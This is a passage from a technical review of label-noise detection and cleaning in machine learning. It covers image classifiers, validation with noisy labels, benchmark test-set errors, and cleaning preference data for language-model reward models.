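Rare classes are the clearest case, as with the skin lesions that Co-teaching discarded. In the benchmark by George and colleagues, filtering usually made small classes smaller relative to large ones. Suppose a set of 1,000 messages contains 100 spam messages, and a detector removes 100 messages, half of them spam. The share of spam falls from 10% to 5.6%, which makes spam even more unusual in the next model's training data.

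Calibration largely stopped detectors from removing examples from small classes faster than from the dataset as a whole. Chibane and colleagues illustrate the difference with a set of real text messages, about 10% of which are spam. Without calibration, the five most suspicious messages were all labelled "spam", three of them correctly. With calibration, three of the top five were mislabelled, including two spam messages that the labelling rules had marked as legitimate.

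Filtering each class separately, for example by keeping the most trusted half of every class, prevents any class from disappearing. George and colleagues found that this made little difference on most datasets and had small effects in either direction on the others. Removing the same share from every class preserves the balance, but it removes too much from clean classes and too little from noisy ones. Kuan and Mueller's correction, which subtracts each class's average confidence, also had little or no effect on the final classifiers in tests by Chibane and colleagues.

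Rare subgroups within a class are harder to protect, because no label identifies them. If most photographs of cows show them on grass, a detector may flag correctly labelled photographs of cows on a beach. Keeping a fixed share of all cow photographs does not prevent this, since the ones kept can all show cows on grass. Removing the beach photographs may hardly change overall accuracy, but the model will do worse on cows on beaches.

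Examples near the boundary between two classes are also valuable because they show where the boundary lies. A classifier easily learns to separate typical cats from typical dogs, so one more typical cat adds little. If a detector removes the cats that look most like dogs, the new model learns a boundary that is too close to the typical cats and misclassifies cats that look like dogs.

### When removal made a model worse: Google Play

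The loss of boundary cases probably explains a negative result from September 2026. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026) studied 870,514 apps. Their model predicts from an app's store listing whether Google will remove it for breaking the rules. But the labels record only whether the app had disappeared from the store when researchers checked again. An app that its developer withdrew is therefore labelled "removed", and a spam app that Google has not yet caught is labelled "stable".

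They used three detectors. Isolation Forest flags apps with unusual features. The neighbour method flags apps whose label differs from that of most similar apps. The prediction method flags apps whose label differs from the one predicted by a simple classifier that was not trained on them. They did not test small-loss selection or confident learning. The next table shows the model's AUC after they dropped the flagged apps from the 609,359 training examples. The AUC here is the probability that the model rates a random removed app as riskier than a random stable one. It was 0.7927 when no apps were dropped.

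| Apps removed | Number | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by all three detectors | 5,288 | −0.0003 |
| Flagged by Isolation Forest | 30,430 | −0.0018 |
| Flagged by the neighbour method | 162,690 | −0.0048 |
| Flagged by the prediction method | 185,451 | −0.0232 |

None of the removal settings, including several more aggressive ones, improved the model. Switching the labels of the apps that all three detectors flagged did not help either. The changes in AUC ranged from −0.0055 to +0.0001. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues did not test the differences for significance, so the smallest ones may be due to chance.

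The apps that all three detectors flagged make up less than 1% of the data, too few to have much effect even if every label was wrong. The prediction method flagged too many apps. Its classifier disagreed with the labels of 30% of them, and much of this disagreement probably reflects how hard the task is. The classifier was also linear, so it flagged apps that follow more complicated patterns, which the final model could have learned. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues conclude that the flagged sets contain many of the difficult cases that determine the decision boundary.

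Some independent evidence suggests that the detectors found wrong labels. Apps flagged by all three detectors were only 0.43 times as common as expected among removed apps that two malware scanners also considered malicious. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues also trained a model only on flagged apps and found that its predictions were mostly the reverse of the test labels, with an AUC of 0.25. This second result is weaker evidence because two of the detectors select apps whose features point to the opposite label, so it would also occur if the labels were correct but the apps were unusual.

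The test labels contain the same kind of errors as the training labels. If developers often withdraw a certain type of harmless app, a model that learns to predict "removed" for such apps gets a higher AUC, although it gets worse at predicting rule violations. Cleaning the training data could therefore make the model better at predicting violations and still lower its AUC. Removing flagged examples did not help predict the labels in this study, but the study can't show whether it helped predict violations of the rules Google enforces.

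### When removal made a model worse: open-set noise

Removing open-set noise can lower accuracy even when detection is perfect. de Santana and Cordeiro added CIFAR-100 images with random CIFAR-10 labels to the CIFAR-10 training set, then retrained the network without those images. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images fell from 95.11% to 93.77% with 30% open-set noise, and from 95.11% to 90.98% with 60%. Among the unlearning methods, NegGrad, which changed the network least, had the highest accuracy at 30% noise, 95.03%.

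Their explanation is that an image from outside the ten classes, such as a lamp labelled "dog", does not contradict the correct labels, whereas a network trained on a cat labelled "dog" learns something false about cats. The network can still learn useful visual features from the lamp image, such as edges and textures, so removing images like it leaves the network less to learn from.

*Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* (2021) added randomly labelled images to a version of CIFAR-10 that already had 40% symmetric noise. Added images from outside the ten classes became harmless as their number grew, while those from within the classes continued to lower accuracy. *Partial-label Learning with Mixed Closed-set and Open-set Out-of-candidate Examples* (2023) suggests that the outside images may be harmless because fitting their random labels uses up some of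 the network's capacity, leaving less for memorising wrong labels on the original images.

The size of the effect in de Santana and Cordeiro's experiment is uncertain. They write in one place that the outside images replaced CIFAR-10 images and in another that the outside images were inserted. If the outside images replaced 60% of the set, only 20,000 CIFAR-10 images remained, yet the network surprisingly scored exactly the same as with 35,000. If the outside images were added, removing them should have restored the original training set and its accuracy. It is also hard to explain why retraining scored 75.64% with 30% open-set and 30% closed-set noise, when it should have had about as many correct images as in the case that scored 90.98%.

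The results still give a good reason not to remove open-set examples automatically, but they may not apply to data where the open-set images share a pattern. For example, if every photograph of a lamp has the label "dog", the network will learn to call lamps dogs, which matters if it later encounters lamps.

### Choosing a treatment

The following procedure starts from the type of noise, its rate, and the number of labels that people can check.

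1. Check a random sample of the flagged examples and another of the kept ones. Use them to estimate precision, recall and the noise rate, and record how many of the errors are open-set.
2. If the budget covers the whole flagged set, relabel it by hand. If it covers only part of it, start with the most suspicious examples and those from rare classes. Apply the remaining steps to the examples that nobody has checked.
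3. If most of the errors are open-set, keep the examples unless a test on correctly labelled data shows that removing them helps.
4. If only a few per cent of the labels are wrong, leave the unchecked examples as they are unless precision is high, since there is little to gain from removing them.
5. If the noise rate is higher and most errors are closed-set, remove the unchecked examples when precision is clearly above the break-even level of 1/4 + η/2 for two classes. When it is lower, keep them or give them less weight. For image networks, also try dropping only the labels, as DivideMix does.
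6. Let a model change labels only if the checked sample shows that a + p is well above 1.
7. If a large model has already trained on the errors, fine-tune it on the kept examples first, and retrain it only if the remaining loss of accuracy justifies the cost.

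## Choosing a model when the validation labels are also wrong

People use held-out validation data to decide when to stop training, which settings to use and which finished model to deploy. The validation set is usually a random part of the noisy dataset, so it has about the same share of wrong labels. George and colleagues found that filtering no longer helped when they used such labels to choose its settings. But noisy validation labels often still lead to the right choice. The result depends mostly on whether the models make the same mistakes as the labellers.

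### Symmetric noise shrinks the gap between models

Suppose a model's true accuracy is A, and a share η of the validation labels is wrong, spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes. The model's prediction matches the given label in two cases. In the first, both are right, which happens for a share (1 − η)A of the examples. In the second, the model makes a mistake and the label happens to be the same wrong class. Whichever wrong class the model picks, the label is that class with probability η/(K − 1). Adding the two cases gives

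noisy accuracy = (1 − η)A + η(1 − A)/(K − 1)

With 10 classes and 40% symmetric noise in the validation labels, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 54.4%, and one with 85% scores 51.7%. The better model still leads, but by 2.8 points instead of 5. Symmetric noise multiplies every gap in accuracy by 1 − ηK/(K − 1), where η is the noise rate and K is the number of classes. The factor is 0.56 in this example. The ranking stays the same as long as the factor is positive, which with ten classes means any noise rate below 90%. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, tested the linear relationship between clean and noisy accuracy by training a network on MNIST with 36% symmetric noise. The network's accuracies after every epoch lay almost exactly on the predicted line.

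Detecting a smaller gap takes more validation examples. For the gap to be at least twice its standard error, the typical size of its random error, testing the 90% and 85% models on separate samples takes about 350 examples per model with clean labels and about 2,600 with 40% noise.

Testing both models on the same examples requires far fewer examples, because only those on which exactly one model matches the label affect the accuracy gap. If only the better model is right on 8% of the images, only the other is right on 3%, and they give identical predictions on the rest, about 170 clean examples or 360 noisy ones are enough. If the models differ on as many images but are only one percentage point apart in accuracy, the comparison needs 4,400 clean examples or 9,200 noisy ones. Under symmetric noise, a noisy validation set is therefore about as useful as a clean one a little under half its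 size.

### When the noisy ranking is wrong

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove a result that also covers asymmetric noise. They assume that the noise depends only on the true class and satisfies the first condition for small-loss selection, which is that the most common label in each class is the right one (T_ii > T_ij). They also assume that the candidates include a perfect classifier. This classifier then has the highest possible noisy accuracy, 1 − η, and any classifier whose noisy accuracy approaches 1 − η must approach perfect accuracy on the true labels.

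The theorem holds because every mistake lowers noisy accuracy. For an example of class i, the right prediction matches the label with probability T_ii, while a wrong prediction j matches it with probability T_ij. A mistake therefore lowers the probability of a match by T_ii − T_ij, which is always positive under the theorem's assumption. Some mistakes lower it much more than others, so the theorem does not guarantee that noisy accuracy will rank two imperfect models correctly.

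Suppose 55% of cats are labelled "cat" and 45% "dog". Calling a cat a dog then lowers the expected noisy accuracy on that image by only 0.10, while calling it a horse lowers it by 0.55. A model that calls 20% of cats dogs has a noisy accuracy of 53.0% on cats, and a model that calls 5% of cats horses has 52.3%. The first model scores higher on the noisy labels, although its true accuracy on cats is 80% and the second model's is 95%.

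Toner and Storkey prove that symmetric noise is the only kind for which the model with the highest noisy accuracy is the best one in every possible set of candidates. They also fitted decision trees of different depths to data with 42% pairflip noise, and the depth with the highest noisy accuracy had a true accuracy 18% below that of the best depth.

#### A reversal with instance-dependent noise

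Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, found a similar reversal between two image classifiers. They trained both on data with 40% instance-dependent noise and tested them on 50,000 images with the same kind of noise. One classifier used Co-teaching. The other started from a network pretrained on images without labels, and they gave it weaker regularisation, expecting it to do worse. They then simulated people relabelling the most suspicious validation images.

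| Validation labels | Co-teaching | Pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 69.9% | 65.8% |
| 40% wrong | 45.9% | 46.5% |
| After relabelling 10% of the images | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| After relabelling 20% of the images | 55.9% | 55.3% |

Anyone choosing by the noisy labels would have deployed the model that was actually four points worse. If the noise had been symmetric, Co-teaching would have led by about 2.3 points. Bernhardt and colleagues explain that models can learn patterns of error from the training labels that also occur in the validation labels. Repeating those errors raises a model's validation score. After 10% of the images were relabelled, the difference between the two models was no larger than the variation between runs. After 20% were relabelled, Co-teaching had a small but clearer lead.

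### Errors in public test sets

Researchers also compare models on public test sets, which contain wrong labels too. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. They flagged possible errors with confident learning, then asked five paid online workers whether each example matched its given label, the class the model preferred, both or neither. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers chose it.

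| Dataset | Flagged examples checked | Confirmed as errors | Detection precision | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.83% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 55% | 2.90% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% | 10.12% |
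| AudioSet (sounds) | 307 | 275 | 90% | 1.35% |

Across all ten datasets, the workers confirmed 51% of the candidates on average, and the average error rate was at least 3.3%. Not all of these errors are plain mistakes, since a majority of workers chose the model's class instead of the given label for only 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet errors. In the other cases, they chose both classes or neither, or did not reach a majority.

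#### Did the rankings change?

Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models, because the corrected images were a small part of the test set. On the 1,428 images with a clear correction, however, the ranking almost reversed. NASNet, a large network, fell from first on the original labels of these images to 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first.

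Northcutt and colleagues then estimated what would happen on noisier datasets by removing correctly labelled images, which raised the share of test images with corrected labels. That share was originally 2.9%. Once it reached about 9%, ResNet-18 had a higher corrected accuracy than the larger ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, the smaller VGG-11 overtook VGG-19 after the share rose by about five percentage points. The researchers suggest that large networks learn systematic labelling errors more closely than small ones, and that small networks may therefore be the better choice for noisy data.

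Part of the reversal may come from how the images were selected. A ResNet-50 flagged candidates, and an image counted as correctable only if the workers preferred the class that this network had suggested. Mislabelled images for which the network predicted the same wrong label were much less likely to be flagged. This selection should favour ResNet-50 and similar networks on the corrected labels, and ResNet-50 did rise from 20th place to 2nd. The simulated noisier test sets have the same bias, since they contain a larger share of the same images.

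#### The errors that nobody flagged

Northcutt and colleagues also asked experts to review 1,934 ImageNet images, one flagged and one unflagged image from each class where possible. The experts spent about 67 seconds on each image, compared with 5 seconds for the online workers. They found problems with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of the images in the whole set were unflagged, its error rate is closer to 20% than 6%, and confident learning found only about a quarter of the errors.

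Most of the problems in the unflagged set were images that showed both suggested classes. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images had a clear correction, compared with 17.7% of the flagged ones, but the unflagged set is so much larger that it contains more than half of the clearly correctable errors. The estimated error rate was also well above 6% in both human relabellings of ImageNet that Guo compared.

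### Choosing when to stop training

Choosing an epoch from a single training run seems easier than choosing between different models. Toner and Storkey tested what they call Noisy Early Stopping, ending training once accuracy on the noisy validation labels had not improved for ten epochs.

A comparison of early stopping on noisy and clean validation labels covered ten noisy datasets and six loss functions. In 93% of the settings, stopping on noisy labels did at least as well as stopping on clean ones, or the two results overlapped when allowing for variation between runs. On MNIST with symmetric noise and ordinary cross-entropy, accuracy was 88.4% with noisy validation labels, 88.3% with clean ones, and 34.2% without early stopping.

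The 93% figure is a lenient measure of success. In one setting on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, noisy labels gave 54% and clean labels 75%, but these results still overlap because the noisy-label result varied by 28 points between runs. The ten-epoch rule can also stop training too soon, whichever labels it uses. On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise and a loss correction that used the true error rates, training to the end reached 89.6%, while early stopping reached 84.6% with noisy labels and 85.4% with clean ones. Saving the model after every epoch and choosing among the saved models after a full run avoids this problem.

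Chen and colleagues tested the same idea on Clothing1M, whose label errors are real and depend on the image. They trained a network with cross-entropy and used 14,000 validation images to choose the epoch. Test accuracy was 69.1% with noisy validation labels and 69.0% with clean ones. On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, using 5,000 noisy validation labels to choose the epoch gave 89.1%, compared with 79.5% for the last epoch.

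It is not clear why this works so well when the theory guarantees it only for symmetric noise. One possible reason is that memorising wrong training labels usually makes a network's predictions on new images more erratic, which lowers both clean and noisy accuracy. On the pairflip data where the decision trees had failed, Toner and Storkey found that a neural network reached its highest clean and noisy accuracy at almost the same epoch. They also found that noisy and clean early stopping gave the same results until the noise rate was so high that the right label was no longer the most common one for each class.

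#### Stopping without validation data

Setting aside validation data leaves fewer examples for training. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, avoid this with Label Wave. After each epoch, the method counts the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch, then averages this count over the last few epochs. The count falls while the network learns the correct labels. It rises again when the network starts to fit many wrong labels, because fitting them changes its predictions on other examples. Label Wave returns the network from the first low point in the averaged count.

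In the main tests by Yuan and colleagues, the chosen epoch's test accuracy was always less than one percentage point below that of the best epoch. These tests included symmetric and instance-dependent noise at rates of up to 80%, and the human errors in CIFAR-10N. The next table compares Label Wave with noisy validation sets of different sizes, for models trained using cross-entropy with 40% symmetric noise.

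| Data set aside for validation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.3% | 49.7% |
| 10% | 79.9% | 48.4% |
| 20% | 78.9% | 46.0% |
| 30% | 77.4% | 43.7% |
| None (Label Wave) | 81.6% | 51.0% |

Much of Label Wave's advantage comes from training on the data that a validation set would hold out, so the advantage is small when that set is only 5% of the data. Another way to use all the data is to choose the number of epochs on a validation set and then retrain on everything, which requires a second training run. Label Wave also can't replace a validation set for other decisions, such as choosing between settings or training methods. It counts changes in predictions, and a network with a higher learning rate may change its predictions more often for reasons unrelated to wrong labels.

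#### How far the chosen epoch falls short

The results of the medical benchmark by Ma and colleagues are less favourable to noisy validation. For each method, they recorded the highest test accuracy of any epoch and the test accuracy of the epoch with the highest accuracy on the noisy validation set. The next table shows the difference between the two, in percentage points, on the three datasets with real labelling errors.

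| Method | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.1 | 3.6 | 8.8 |
| SCE | 3.8 | 0.6 | 10.7 |
| CDR | 1.5 | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| VolMinNet | 11.7 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Co-teaching | 11.3 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| DivideMix | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A small difference does not mean that the method did well. DivideMix had a difference of zero on CheXpert, but its best epoch reached only 33.6%, compared with 49.0% for SCE.

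Wrong validation labels cause only part of these losses. The best epoch is the one that scored highest on the test set, so its accuracy is partly luck. DRTiD also has only 400 validation images, which gives an accuracy of 60% a standard error of about 2.4 points even if every label is right. On PathMNIST, which has about 10,000 validation images, ordinary training with 50% instance-dependent noise lost only 0.3 points. With 90% noise, however, the best epoch of DISC reached 19.0% but the chosen one reached 4.7%, which is worse than random guessing among nine classes.

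Chen and colleagues consider even a small noisy validation set reliable. They calculate that, with 1,000 validation examples, there is a 99% probability that a model's true accuracy on noisy labels is at most 4.8 points below its measured accuracy. But with ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, a 4.8-point difference in accuracy on noisy labels corresponds to an 8.6-point difference on correct labels. The bound also holds only for a single model chosen in advance. If it has to hold for the models from 100 epochs at once, the 4.8-point margin rises to 6.8 points.

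### Cleaning the validation set

Noisy accuracy is a reasonable way to choose an epoch when the validation set is large and the correct label is the most common one within each true class. Label Wave is useful when data are too scarce to set any aside for validation. For choosing between training methods or detectors, having people check some of the validation labels is safer. Bernhardt and colleagues recommend spending the relabelling budget on the validation set until its labels are good enough, and then on the training set.

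The simplest approach is to check a random sample and ignore the other labels. In the example above, about 170 checked images were enough to detect a five-point gap, but a one-point gap took 4,400. A detector can make the work go further by choosing which labels to check. Bernhardt and colleagues rank the examples by

priority = loss of the given label − entropy of the prediction

The entropy is high when the predicted probability is spread over several classes, which suggests that people will also find the image ambiguous. Suppose two images labelled "dog" both have a dog probability of 10%, and so a loss of 2.30. The first has a cat probability of 90%, which gives an entropy of 0.33. The second has probabilities of 50% for "cat" and 40% for "deer", which gives an entropy of 0.94. Subtracting the entropy from the loss gives the first image a priority of 1.98 and the second 1.36. Reviewers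 add labels to an image until one class has the most votes, so clear cases need fewer reviewers. In a simulation on CIFAR-10 images, a random order needed 2.5 times as many new labels as this ranking to make 90% of the labels correct.

In the comparison between Co-teaching and the pretrained network, 86.8% of the first 10% of images selected for relabelling were mislabelled (precision). These were only 22% of all the mislabelled images (recall), and relabelling them reduced the noise rate from 40% to 31.3%.

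Correcting every flagged error by hand leaves a share η(1 − r) of the validation labels wrong, where η is the noise rate and r is the detector's recall, whatever its precision. Suppose the noise is symmetric and the detector misses errors at random. With ten classes and 40% noise, a true accuracy gap of 5 points between two models then appears as 3.9 points at 50% recall and 4.8 points at 90%. But detectors do not miss errors at random, and the errors they leave behind can do more harm than the original noise.

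#### Bias towards the model that flags the errors

Suppose two models, X and Y, are each 90% accurate on 10,000 validation images and are never both wrong on the same image. The labels are wrong on 2,000 of the images. Each model repeats the labeller's mistake on 300 of these and makes its other 700 mistakes on correctly labelled images. A detector that flags every image where X's prediction differs from the label finds 1,700 of the 2,000 wrong labels and wrongly flags 700 correct ones, so its recall is 85% and its precision is 71%.

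| Treatment of the validation set | Labels still wrong | Measured accuracy of X | Measured accuracy of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it unchanged | 20% | 76% | 76% |
| People correct the flagged labels | 3% | 93% | 87% |
| Remove the flagged images | 3.9% | 100% | 86.8% |
| Replace the flagged labels with X's predictions | 10% | 100% | 80% |
| People correct every label | 0% | 90% | 90% |

The two models are equally good, and they score equally well on the original noisy labels. After people correct the flagged labels, 97% of the labels are right, but X appears to be six points better. The 300 remaining errors are exactly the ones that X repeats, so on these images X's mistakes count as correct and Y's correct predictions count as mistakes.

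Each missed error of this kind raises X's score by one example and lowers Y's by one, so the false gap can be as large as 2η(1 − r). With 20% noise, keeping the gap below two points requires a recall of more than 95%. High precision does not reduce this bias when people check the flagged labels. Precision matters more when nobody checks them, because removing the flagged images also removes all the correctly labelled images that X gets wrong, and relabelling the flagged images with X's predictions turns X's mistakes into labels.

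The bias can arise even when X is not one of the candidates, because a model trained on the same noisy labels as the detector, or with a similar architecture, will probably share some of its mistakes. Bernhardt and colleagues therefore advise training the image-selection model only on the test set and not using it as a candidate. In their own validation experiment, however, they trained the selection model on the same noisy training data as the two classifiers. They also suggest selecting images with several different models, which should reduce the bias but cannot find errors that all the models repeat.

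A random sample of the unflagged images corrects the bias. People check the flagged images and this sample, and the model's accuracy is then

estimated accuracy = F · (accuracy on flagged images) + (1 − F) · (accuracy on the unflagged sample)

Here F is the flagged share of the validation set, and both accuracies use only labels that people have checked. In the example, F is 24%. X is right on 70.8% of the flagged images and would be right on about 96.1% of the unflagged sample, which gives an overall accuracy of 90%. For Y, the figures are 87.5% and about 90.8%, which also give 90%. The reviewers should not see either model's predictions, which could influence the labels they choose.

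## Preference data and machine-generated labels for language models

Developers tune language models partly on preference datasets, in which each example has a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better answer. Where people can't supply enough reliable labels, developers may use labels written by another model, sometimes a weaker one. Both kinds of labels contain many errors, and the earlier detectors apply to both with small changes. But errors are harder to define here than in labels for photographs of cats and dogs, because two people can prefer different answers without either being mistaken.

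### From loss to reward gap

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, the reward. The language model then learns to write answers that get high rewards. The reward model itself learns from pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Let g be the reward gap, the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected one's. The standard model of preferences, named after Bradley and Terry, gives the label a probability of 1/(1 + e^−g), so that

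loss = ln(1 + e^−g)

A pair with a gap of 2 has a loss of 0.13, and one with a gap of −2 has a loss of 2.13. The loss always falls as the gap grows, so flagging the pairs with the smallest gaps is the same as flagging those with the highest losses. A pair has only two possible labels, so the earlier two-class rules for removing examples and switching labels also apply.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) tunes the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward for an answer depends on how much more likely the model has become to produce that answer since tuning began, so every pair still has a reward gap.

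### Errors and disagreements

Some preference labels are wrong. People get tired or choose at random, and language models acting as judges may favour long answers that contain mistakes. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 21% to 27% of labels are wrong in a dataset of forum-post summaries, and 36% to 42% in SHP, a dataset of forum replies.

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran confident learning on five datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. These figures are not error rates. If a classifier can't predict a two-class label at all, its predictions differ from about half of the labels, so 48% may only mean that preferences in SHP are hard to predict. HH-RLHF has about twice as many labels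 as training pairs, which suggests that the researchers labelled each answer separately as good or bad. If so, a good answer that lost to a better one would look mislabelled. A low figure doesn't prove that the labels are clean either. A language model generated the labels in UltraFeedback, and a classifier can learn that model's consistent mistakes and fail to flag them.

Other labels are contested rather than wrong. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two pairs of answers. In the first, the user asks for an appointment at 10 AM and one answer changes it to 2 PM, so anyone who prefers that answer has made an error. In the second, one answer offers practical help and the other sympathy, and people choose according to what they value. The paper's proposed method, also called CleanRM, still assumes one true preference and treats the other choice as noise. George and colleagues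 count a label as an error only if its true probability is below a chosen threshold. If 60% of people prefer the practical answer and 40% the sympathetic one, neither label is an error under any threshold below 40%.

Removing the minority's labels also changes what the reward model learns. With a 60–40 split, the average loss is lowest at a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, a slight preference. If a detector removes the 40%, the remaining labels all agree, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and the model learns that the practical answer is far better. Asking several people to label a sample of the flagged pairs helps to distinguish errors from disagreements. If nearly all of them reverse the original label, it was probably an error, and if they split, it probably reflects a disagreement.

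Zhang and colleagues looked for similar differences in the training losses of HH-RLHF pairs. Some pairs whose loss stayed high throughout training had labels that look plainly wrong. In one, a user asked how to steal a neighbour's jewellery, and the chosen answer explained how to break in while the rejected one declined to advise. Pairs whose loss fluctuated a lot included many that people also find hard to judge, such as a choice between two pizza recipes.

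They then trained reward models on the full dataset and on different halves of it, and used each reward model to tune a language model. On prompts that test helpfulness, the low-loss half produced a better language model than the full dataset did. That model won 40.7% of comparisons with reference answers and lost 21.6%, while the model from the full dataset won 32.0% and lost 25.0%. The model from the half whose losses fluctuated most won 25.3% and lost 47.4%. Part of the benefit of the low-loss half may come from easier pairs instead of cleaner labels, because low-loss pairs also tend to be those where one answer is clearly better.

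### Two reward models that check each other

Zhang and colleagues' Collaborative Reward Modeling adapts Co-teaching to preference pairs. As in Co-teaching, two models exchange their low-loss selections in every batch, but the keep rate 1 − τ is fixed from the start. The main change is that one of the models computes the reward gap of every pair at the start of each epoch, and training then runs from the largest gap to the smallest. This order is meant to keep the two models at a similar level before they reach the hard and mislabelled pairs. After training, the developer keeps whichever model does better on held-out pairs.

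Zhang and colleagues swapped some of the labels in HH-RLHF at random, on top of any errors already there. The next table shows the trained models' accuracy on RewardBench, a separate set of answer pairs for testing reward models.

| Training method | No labels swapped | 20% swapped | 40% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| One model selecting for itself | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
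| Sorting without selection | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| Exchange without sorting | 75.1% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
| Sorting and exchange | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

With 40% of the labels swapped, sorting alone gained 7.1 of the full method's 9.9 points, although it discards nothing. Sorting may even weaken the selection, because the models discard 30% of each batch both at the start of an epoch, where nearly all labels are right, and at the end, where many pairs are mislabelled.

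The improvement is also uneven. With 40% of the labels swapped, accuracy rose from 72% to 86% on reasoning questions, but fell from 71% to 69% on safety and from 44% to 35% on difficult chat questions. The unweighted mean of RewardBench's four categories rose only from 67.3% to 68.8%. On held-out pairs from HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 61.1%. Those test labels are noisy too, which makes the measured gain smaller than the true gain, but even if 25% of them were wrong, the true gain would be only twice as large.

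Collaborative Reward Modeling detected mislabelled pairs slightly better than the loss from ordinary training did. When each method flagged the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, precision was 83% for Collaborative Reward Modeling and 78% for ordinary training. Removing the flagged pairs would leave about 11% of the remaining labels wrong with Collaborative Reward Modeling and about 15% with ordinary training.

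The discarded share τ had to be lower than the noise rate. With 40% of the labels swapped, accuracy was 74.4% at τ = 0.3 but 69.8% at τ = 0.4. On handwritten digits, by contrast, Co-teaching did better when Han and colleagues moderately overestimated the noise rate.

Training two models takes 2.6 times as much computation as training one of the same size. In one comparison, however, a pair of models with 3 billion weights each reached 77.2%, while a single model with 7 billion weights reached 73.0% using a similar amount of computation.

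### Removing pairs or swapping their labels

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compare 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Ten of the methods combine one of five detectors with either removing the flagged pairs or swapping their labels:

- The LLM judge flags a pair if GPT-4o, a large language model, scores the rejected answer higher.
- The reward gap detector trains eight reward models on the dataset and flags the pairs with the smallest average gap.
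- The unanimous vote flags a pair if all six members of a committee of public reward models prefer the rejected answer.
- The majority vote flags it if more than half of them do.
- The difficulty gap compares how much the prompt helps a language model to predict each answer.

The other three methods only remove examples. Two select complex or varied prompts, and the third uses the difficulty score of the chosen answer.

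Yeh and Li tuned Llama3-8B, an open language model, with DPO on each cleaned version of four datasets. They measured the win-tie rate, which is the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o judged the new model's answer at least as good as that of a model tuned on the uncleaned data. They also measured the average reward given by a reward model that was not used for cleaning. The average reward is easier to interpret, because ties count in favour of cleaning and can push the win-tie rate above 50% even when the two models are equally good. The next table shows the average reward with removal and, after the slash, with swapping.

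| Detector | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| LLM judge | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Reward gap | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
| Majority vote | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
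| Difficulty gap | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |

Removal did better than swapping in 16 of the 20 comparisons. It beat no cleaning in 13 of the 20, while swapping did so in only 3. Across all 13 methods and four datasets, cleaning lowered the average reward in 30 of 52 cases. Selecting complex or varied prompts without looking at the labels raised the average reward on three of the four datasets.

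Swapping fixes a pair only if the labeller chose the wrong answer. Yeh and Li examined 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions that gave no product information. Both answers to such a prompt tend to be generic or made up, so neither label is useful. These pairs resemble open-set noise, which relabelling can't correct either. Some of the other flagged pairs were labelled correctly, and swapping made them wrong.

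Some of the results on PKU-SafeRLHF are hard to explain by label quality. The majority vote flags every pair that the unanimous vote flags, and others besides. Removing the pairs flagged by the unanimous vote cut the average reward from 6.32 to 3.27, but removing the larger set flagged by the majority vote raised it to 8.48. Individual training runs may therefore vary a great deal. On Anthropic-HH, removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs by reward gap gave average rewards of 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06, with no clear trend.

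The advantage of removal by majority vote is better established, because Yeh and Li repeated the test with other training algorithms. Removal raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of eight algorithms and four datasets. With four other language models, it raised the average reward in all eight tests on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

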